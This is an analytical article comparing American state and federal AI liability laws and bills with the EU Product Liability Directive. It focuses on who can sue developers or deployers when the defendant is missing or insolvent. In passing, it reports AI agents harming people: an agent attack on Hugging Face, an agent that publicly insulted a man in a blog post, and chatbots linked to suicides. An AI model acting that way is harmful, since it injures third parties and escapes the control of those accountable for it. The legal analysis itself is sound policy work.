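In 2025, California's governor signed two AI laws, two weeks apart, that differ on who can sue companies for violations. Only officials can sue a frontier developer that breaches the reporting rules in SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks. But anyone injured by a breach of SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, can sue the company that runs the chatbot.

Several bills since then would let victims sue a developer they can find, but fewer deal with a defendant who is missing or insolvent. The table compares three American state laws, a European directive and four American proposals. The ARCH Act is a model bill, a draft that a campaign group offers to state legislators.

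| Law or bill | Who may sue | Whom | Harm and standard | Remedy | If the defendant is missing or insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | Frontier developers | Breach of safety reporting duties; no injury needed | Up to $1 million a violation | No rule |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general | Frontier developers | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No rule |
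| California SB 243 | Anyone a breach injures | Companion chatbot operators | Breach of disclosure and child safety duties | Actual loss or $1,000 a violation, whichever is greater; legal fees; court orders | No rule |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Individuals | Makers of products, including software | Injury, property damage, lost data; strict liability for defects | Compensation | Importers and others answer for foreign makers; states may create funds |
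| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Individuals, classes, attorneys general | Developers, some deployers | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm; negligence, and strict liability for defects | Damages, legal fees, court orders | Deployer stands in |
| ARCH Act (model state bill) | Victims, classes, attorney general | Frontier developers | Catastrophes above set thresholds; strict liability | Damages; penalties for the state | Other developers of the same model pay |
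| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Prosecutors; civil suits too | Operators and developers of AI agents | Hacking; lack of reasonable safeguards | Criminal and civil penalties | No rule reported |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Federal and some state attorneys general | Frontier developers | Breach of safety planning and audit duties | Up to $1 million a day for each violation | No rule |

### Safety laws that only officials enforce

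SB 53 applies to companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. According to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's revenue equals the maximum fine for one violation about every 13 minutes. The law creates a private right to sue only for employees whom a developer punishes for reporting a danger.

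New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 expressly denied victims a private right of action. In a bill text published by the New York State Senate, anyone who buys all the rights to a model also takes over the developer's duties. Under such a clause, a developer could shed responsibility for a risky model by selling it to a company with no assets, much as Texas drillers sell ageing wells.

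Private suits fit these duties badly, which is probably one reason legislators did not provide for them. A missing report has not yet hurt anyone. If courts awarded a fixed sum to every resident for each late document, lawyers could collect for paperwork errors, as they did under Illinois's biometric law. Politics also mattered, because California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and its sponsor then proposed a narrower one about transparency. Even SB 1047 had left enforcement of its safety rules to officials.

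Victims of an accident can still sue for negligence, and these laws may help them. If a developer promised in its published plan to isolate its test systems but did not, the plan would be among the plaintiff's best evidence.

### Chatbot users in California

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to keep a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If the operator knows that a user is a child, it must also remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human. Anyone who suffers an injury because of a breach can recover the greater of $1,000 per violation or actual losses, plus legal fees.

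These awards may still be too small to support an individual suit. If a family has an 80% chance of winning and must pay its lawyer's $5,000 fee only if it loses, suing over one $1,000 violation loses the family $200 on average. Suing over three violations would gain it $1,400 on average. A child who chatted for nine hours without a reminder might have suffered three violations or one, depending on how courts count them. Illinois courts also had to decide how to count violations in cases over fingerprint scans.

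The law protects users of the product, who can at least name the company behind it, but not a stranger whose picture somebody else uploads. It also doesn't help when an operator abroad ignores the suit.

### Substitute defendants in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the same date by which member states must write it into national law. It makes companies strictly liable for damage that their defective products cause. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can instead sue:

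1. the company that imported the product into the EU, or the maker's authorised representative there;
2. if neither exists, a company that handled storage, packing or delivery for the maker;
3. if the victim cannot identify any of these, a distributor that fails within a month to name one of them or its own supplier.

An online marketplace can also be liable in that last situation if it presents the product in a way that makes an ordinary consumer think the marketplace is the seller.

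These rules work well for a robot vacuum cleaner from Shenzhen that starts a fire, because somebody had to bring it into Europe. An app downloaded from a server in Minsk may have no importer or warehouse. An app store might count as a distributor, but there is no distributor when the operator runs his own website. Large American developers are easier to reach because many have European subsidiaries, and the EU's AI Act requires most foreign makers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative.

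The importer must pay even if the foreign maker is rich, but if a European maker goes bankrupt, no other company is liable unless it supplied a defective part. For example, if a start-up's chatbot is defective because of the model inside it, the victim could sue the model's developer. When nobody liable can pay, or nobody is liable, Article 8 allows but does not require member states to use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones, preferably without public money.

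The directive also leaves out much of the harm AI does. It covers damage to mental health only if doctors would recognise it, so humiliation alone is not enough. Victims of a fake nude would also have to argue that the app was defective even though it did what its maker intended. Companies cannot claim, so Hugging Face would be excluded. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but abandoned it in 2025.

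### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products. Victims, including those who are not customers, could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. They could also sue under strict liability if the system was unreasonably dangerous during foreseeable use or misuse.

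The bill would help victims of image tools because it counts emotional distress and damage to reputation as harm, even when nobody is physically hurt. A developer also could not avoid liability simply by blaming the user, because people predictably use image generators to make fake nude images of classmates. A plaintiff suing over careless design must normally show that a safer design was available, but not if the design is "manifestly unreasonable", which ought to describe any app made to produce fake nude images of strangers.

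A victim would have four years to sue after discovering both the harm and its cause, and that period would not run while she was a child. The bill would also void contract terms that waive rights or rule out a court procedure, such as a class action. But it sets no fixed award, so few people would sue alone over a loss as small as the $500 hotel booking.

Section 301 allows only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general to sue, even though the headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". A company such as Hugging Face would have to rely on other law or persuade an attorney general to act.

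#### When the deployer stands in

Under Section 302, the deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer would be if the developer is not in the case because it is insolvent, is beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise cannot be made to answer. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer.

The rule gives businesses a reason to choose suppliers that can pay. Suppose a hotel chain can buy a booking agent from an established company for $100,000 a year or from a start-up with no assets for $70,000. Defects in either would do $50,000 of harm a year. Without the rule, the chain saves $30,000 by choosing the start-up, and customers bear the losses. Under the rule, the chain must pay for the harm the start-up can't cover, which raises the cost of the start-up's agent to $120,000. The chain therefore buys from the established company or insists that the start-up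 carry insurance.

But the bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for personal purposes. Read literally, it could make a retired man liable for defects in his email assistant if the start-up that made it went bankrupt. The boy who used ClothOff would be a deployer too, and if the courts could not reach the company, he could be liable as though he had built the app. That would add little to the victim's existing claim against him, and he probably has no money. Congress could avoid both results by limiting the rule to businesses.

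Two parts of the section also leave a gap. A court need not dismiss the deployer if the developer cannot pay the likely judgment, but the deployer is liable in the developer's place only when the developer is not a party to the case. If a developer with $1 million defends a $50 million claim, the deployer may have to remain in the case without owing anything. A victim might recover more if a nearly bankrupt developer stayed out of the case.

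Hosts and payment companies would mostly escape liability because they don't use or operate the app. The bill also protects a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a change that it did not authorise and could not reasonably have anticipated. Developers of open-weight models will rely on this protection, but people have stripped safeguards from so many published models that it is hard to argue that developers could not have anticipated it.

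#### An agent who can accept the papers

Title IV would require a foreign developer to name someone in the United States to accept court papers before offering an AI system there. The attorney general would publish a register of these agents, and each developer would have to give its full legal name and address. With such a register, the plaintiffs who could not tell whether "WAN" was a company or a label could have looked it up.

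ClothOff could ignore the rule. The only penalty is a ban on deploying the system, which the attorney general would have to ask a court to enforce. The rule would be stronger if app stores, hosts and payment companies had to refuse unregistered systems. A developer that registered could still argue that American courts had no jurisdiction over it, because the bill does not treat naming an agent as consent to be sued.

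### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) in 2026. The act would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage can add up over 12 months, so a chatbot that contributed to 100 separate suicides in a year could qualify. Any victim could sue, alone or in a class action, within six years of discovering the injury.

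The bill would apply only to frontier developers. Others, such as hosts, deployers and users, would still be subject to other laws. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the whole award from any of them. This helps victims when a rich company publishes a model and a poorer frontier developer retrains it. A company that publishes a model's weights would also be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, even if the attacker were anonymous. This rule refers to a "high-capability" model, but the bill never defines that term.

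A parent company would be covered if it ran the model's development or release day to day. A parent that left those decisions to a poorly funded subsidiary might escape liability, as chemical companies can after *Bestfoods*.

The bill does not require developers to hold insurance or any minimum assets. This is a serious omission, because the Institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), warns of failures too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. A developer worth less than $1 billion could not pay in full in any case that qualified through property damage. For a developer worth $500 billion, strict liability would give the right incentive only for accidents causing between $1 billion and $500 billion in damage.

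#### The opposite rule in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, is a bill that uses almost the same thresholds to protect developers. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms include death or serious injury to at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

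If a developer is careless but not reckless and its model does $900 million of property damage, it pays $900 million under ordinary negligence law. If the damage reaches $1.1 billion, the Illinois bill reduces the payment to nothing. A developer whose accident was approaching $1 billion in damage would therefore lose money by containing it. Under the ARCH Act, a careful developer would pay nothing for the smaller accident and $1.1 billion for the larger one. That jump is also arbitrary, but it gives the developer a strong reason to stop the damage from growing.

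The Institute has a second model bill for harms below its thresholds. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) would have states treat frontier models as products under their existing liability laws, because courts are unsure whether the models count as products. Both bills are based on the idea that an AI system should never bear legal responsibility. The ARCH Act would forbid an AI model to own property or be a party to a lawsuit, which would make it hard to create the "algorithmic corporations" that some law professors want AI agents to run.

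### Bills about AI agents

The attack on Hugging Face led members of Congress to write narrower bills. On 7 October 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. But this would help only victims who can identify the developer.

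Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had announced the AI Agent Accountability Act a week earlier. It would hold operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to a Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if he knew that his agent would recklessly cause damage, and a developer if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.

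Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that existing law has trouble with agents because computer crimes usually require human intent. The bill's developer test would avoid that problem. The hacking law already lets victims sue for certain losses, including those of at least $5,000 in a year, but it forbids suits over negligently designed software, and failing to take reasonable precautions looks a lot like negligent design. A company such as Hugging Face could have a strong civil claim if the bill also changes that provision.

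Murphy wants executives to face prison if their products do damage, which would threaten people who have little to fear from a judgment against their company. The bill would not help Scott Shambaugh, because the agent that insulted him in a blog post did not hack anything.

### Federal rules with no place for victims

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte, would rely on auditors and officials and give victims no new claim against developers. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor to assess their handling of catastrophic risk at least every six months. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that defied the order could owe $10 million a day.

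Victims would also lose most claims against the auditor. Without the bill, if a developer went bankrupt after a disaster, victims might sue an auditor that had carelessly approved its safety plan. The bill would allow them to sue the auditor only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence before a federal judge. They could not demand documents from the auditor until the judge had ruled on its request to dismiss the case. Sponsors may fear that nobody would audit a frontier developer if doing so risked a trillion-dollar lawsuit. A cap on the auditor's liability would address that concern and still leave the auditor with some financial risk.

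Senate leaders have been negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes and would let the government block unsafe releases. No text had appeared by mid-September. The main question for victims is whether they could sue over a breach of the design duty. If only officials could sue, victims might still use the breach as evidence in a negligence case, unless Congress forbade that too.

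Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates thought the bill too weak. The reported terms cover officials' powers and do not address victims' claims.

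Unless Congress passes these federal bills before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### The five settings

| Measure | Anonymous user | Small or offshore app | Frontier catastrophe | Agent with no known operator | Small harms to many people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | No help | No help | Plans and incident reports, but no money for victims | No help | No help |
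| SB 243 | No help | Only if a court can reach the operator | No help | No help | Fixed awards for chatbot users |
| EU directive | Maker answers for a defective tool | Others may answer for the maker, but perhaps not for a website | Victims collect only what the maker has | Maker answers, if the victim can identify it | Few of these losses count |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer answers for foreseeable misuse | Deployer stands in | Victims collect only what the developer has | Developer answers, if the victim can identify it | Class actions and legal fees |
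| ARCH Act | Developer answers above the thresholds | No help | Strict liability, up to what the developers are worth | Developer answers above the thresholds | Only if they add up to a catastrophe |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer answers for hacking | Threat of prison, if police can reach the operator | Some help against hacking | Developer answers for hacking | Little help |
| FRONTIER Act | No help | No help | Audits and power to suspend a model | No help | No help |

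The AI LEAD Act has the broadest coverage, mainly because it lets victims sue someone else when the person directly responsible is missing. It is weakest against offshore nudify sites, where the user may be a teenager, the developer is abroad, and no other company is liable in place of either. California's AB 621, which reaches the suppliers that keep such sites online, does more for victims of these sites than any of the broader bills.

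If an agent has no known operator, a victim would need to know which developer's model was involved to sue under the AI LEAD Act or the ARCH Act. The agent that attacked Shambaugh switched between models from several suppliers, and neither bill would make agents carry an identifier. No measure in the table requires a developer to hold enough money to pay for a catastrophe.

### Arguments over letting victims sue

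Sponsors of these bills argue that the threat of lawsuits will make companies build safer products. Durbin said that "opening the courtroom" would force AI companies to develop products with safety in mind (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The Future of Life Institute adds that victims cannot prove carelessness when only a few laboratories hold the evidence. Court-ordered disclosure would partly solve this problem, and strict liability would solve the rest because victims would not have to prove carelessness. But they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

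Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) pointed out that the AI LEAD Act's findings attribute teenagers' deaths to chatbots, although no court had yet found a chatbot company liable. That is a fair criticism of the findings, but a weak reason to keep the cases out of court, where a judge or jury could examine the evidence. A stronger objection is that the bill's definition of an AI system covers any software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to help make decisions, which could include a spreadsheet.

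The White House supports liability but prefers existing law to new rules. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and David Sacks, formerly the administration's chief AI adviser, argue that existing law will work better, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is still unclear whether developers must secure their models against causing harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they ask a model to do.

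Bessent and Sacks have a reasonable case when the victim can identify a solvent developer. Courts can settle the duty of care case by case, as they did for cars. But existing law offers little against an operator hiding in Minsk or a company with no assets, and that will not change with time.

### When federal law overrides state law

Federal preemption, the power of Congress to override state law, matters to private plaintiffs because negligence and product liability are mostly state law. An administration that wants to rely on existing liability must therefore leave state courts free to impose it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot itself repeal them.

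The proposals in Congress differ widely:

- The AI LEAD Act would override only state laws that conflict with it, and would let states give victims stronger protection.
- The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would override some state AI rules but also let states go further, and its savings clause may preserve much of their general consumer law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
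- A House draft of June 2026 would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as Grande (2026) reported in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
- The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports.
- The Senate leaders' bill and Anthropic's draft would each override some state laws. Anthropic said that its wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

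The June draft could have restricted private suits the most. A state law that made training a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity, as the ARCH Act would, plainly targets development. Ordinary negligence law does not, but developers would probably have argued that a verdict over how they trained a model also targeted development.

The FRONTIER Act is much narrower. It would displace most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but victims cannot sue under those provisions anyway. It expressly exempts laws that apply to everyone, which should protect negligence claims. It also expressly exempts laws that protect children from AI, which should protect much of SB 243. The ARCH Act would probably also survive, because it imposes liability for harm and does not require audits or reports.

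The ARCH Act would cancel contract terms that send victims to private arbitration. That may conflict with federal law, because the Supreme Court held in *Concepcion* that states generally cannot cancel such terms. Congress can, so the AI LEAD Act's similar ban would stand. The difference would matter most to a small business that used the developer's model under a contract with an arbitration clause and lost its records in an accident.
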